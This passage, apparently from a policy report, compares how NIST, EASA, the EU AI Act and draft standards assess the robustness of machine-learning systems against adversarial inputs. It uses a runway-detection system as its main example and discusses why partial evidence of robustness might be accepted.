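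In NIST AI 100-2, the US terminology guide, Vassilev and colleagues are more pessimistic about what any such assessment can show. The 2025 edition names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences that have worked best against altered inputs, and notes that each reduces accuracy or requires more computation. For many tasks, no learning method with proven security exists, so Vassilev and colleagues regard the design of defences as an ad hoc process that can fail. They want researchers to test defences against strong adaptive attacks, and suggest that organisations may need to go beyond adversarial testing, for example by deciding how much risk they can tolerate in a given system. The guide is voluntary and sets no pass or fail criteria.

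### Aviation as the strict case

Under European rules for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure (by the 3/n rule), or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aviation assessors therefore also examine how the developer built the system and what happens when part of it fails.

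The main European guidance on machine learning in aircraft is the second issue of a concept paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024). It covers systems that assist a person and systems that make decisions under human oversight. EASA wrote the first issue to show applicants what it might expect of them, ahead of formal requirements.

An applicant first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a runway detector, these might include altitude, visibility and the angle of the sun. Listing a range for each condition isn't always enough. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with a flight envelope, the combinations of speed and altitude at which an aircraft can fly. A speed that is safe near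 the ground may be too slow at high altitude, so separate ranges would include combinations that the aircraft can't fly.

The applicant then has to show that the network is stable, meaning that small fluctuations such as sensor noise don't change its output much. The applicant also has to show that the network handles adverse conditions, including rare cases at the edges of the domain. EASA expects this evidence for the trained network and again for the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. The second check matters because rounding can invalidate a proof about the original network.

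EASA accepts several kinds of evidence, including analysis, tests on data kept separate from training and, where practical, formal methods. This evidence is part of what EASA calls learning assurance, a documented process for finding and correcting errors in the data, the training and the finished model. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much authority the system has and how serious its failure would be.

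The operational design domain covers weather, light and position as well as small changes to pixels, so it is wider than the perturbation sets in most research. But it doesn't describe what an attacker might do. Someone could paint a false marking beside a runway while the altitude, visibility and sun angle stayed well within their limits. EASA handles deliberate attacks mainly through a separate security assessment, in which the applicant identifies threats specific to machine learning and checks that the protections work.

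### What each document specifies

| Document | Perturbation set | Adaptive testing | Pass mark | Retesting after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | None | Not mentioned | An "appropriate" level | Not in Article 15, but Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification |
| Draft prEN 18282 | "Small perturbation", with no size in the definition | Clauses on adversarial testing and attacker knowledge | Clause on acceptance criteria | Clause on when to test during the life cycle |
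| ISO/IEC 24029 | The user chooses | Not a general requirement | The user chooses | The user decides |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Describes several, prescribes none | Advised | None | No requirement |
| EASA concept paper | The applicant defines an operating domain | Security assessment, with no prescribed search | Follows from the system's safety assessment | Aviation rules require approval of design changes |

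No document in the table fixes a perturbation set like the 8/255 limit that image researchers use. This is sensible, because the documents cover uses from lifts to recruitment and no single limit would suit them all. Without a fixed set, the developer usually defines the threat model its own system is tested against, and can make the test easier by assuming a weaker attacker.

### Should an assessor accept imperfect tests?

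An assessor who required a mathematical certificate of robustness against every realistic attack would have to reject nearly every deep network, including some that are safer than the people or older software they would replace. The law requires an acceptable level of risk, which also depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage a successful one does. A developer can reduce both without making the network more robust.

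Suppose a runway detector gives a wrong position once in 10,000 landings, and a separate check based on satellite navigation misses one in 1,000 of those errors. If the two fail independently, an undetected error happens once in 10 million landings. Limiting the detector's use, such as switching it off in fog, can lower the rate further, and monitoring shows whether the estimates hold in service. These safeguards are a good argument for accepting partial evidence of robustness, and aviation has long relied on similar reasoning for other equipment.

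The multiplication is much less reliable against an attacker, who can look for an input that defeats both the detector and the check. This is why the three attack detectors that He and colleagues combined gave little extra protection. Satellite navigation is a better second check than another image network because changing the image does not affect the satellite signal, so the attacker has to interfere with that signal separately. An assessor should therefore count a backup as protection against attack only to the extent that defeating it takes separate work.

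Monitoring has a similar weakness because it only counts failures that somebody notices. People complain about spam in their inbox, so a mail provider soon learns of a new trick. But an employer who interviews a candidate may never find out that the software ranked the CV highly because of hidden keywords. The developer of such software would have to check a random sample of accepted applications by hand, because a low number of reported incidents would be little evidence of robustness.

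Critics of partial evidence also worry that buyers will misread it. A high-risk system that passes its assessment carries the CE mark, which does not show which attacks the testers tried or what share succeeded. The presumption of conformity is a legal rule about who has met a requirement, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that the system resists attack.

Checklists can encourage this misreading. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no check on whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests. On that item alone, a report with many failures gets the same "yes" as a report with none. The guide is not law, and an assessor can ask to see the results.

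Outsiders may struggle to find out what a system had to do to pass. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the draft cybersecurity standard at about €150 a copy. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies develop AI standards.

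A passing result can also become outdated when the product hasn't changed. The image defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" looked robust under a standard set of attacks, but the same model failed under adaptive ones. A rule that requires retesting only after a substantial modification would have left the first result in force. The developer would also need to retest when a better attack appears, and the certificate would need to give the date, the model version and the attacks tried so that a buyer can tell whether it still applies.
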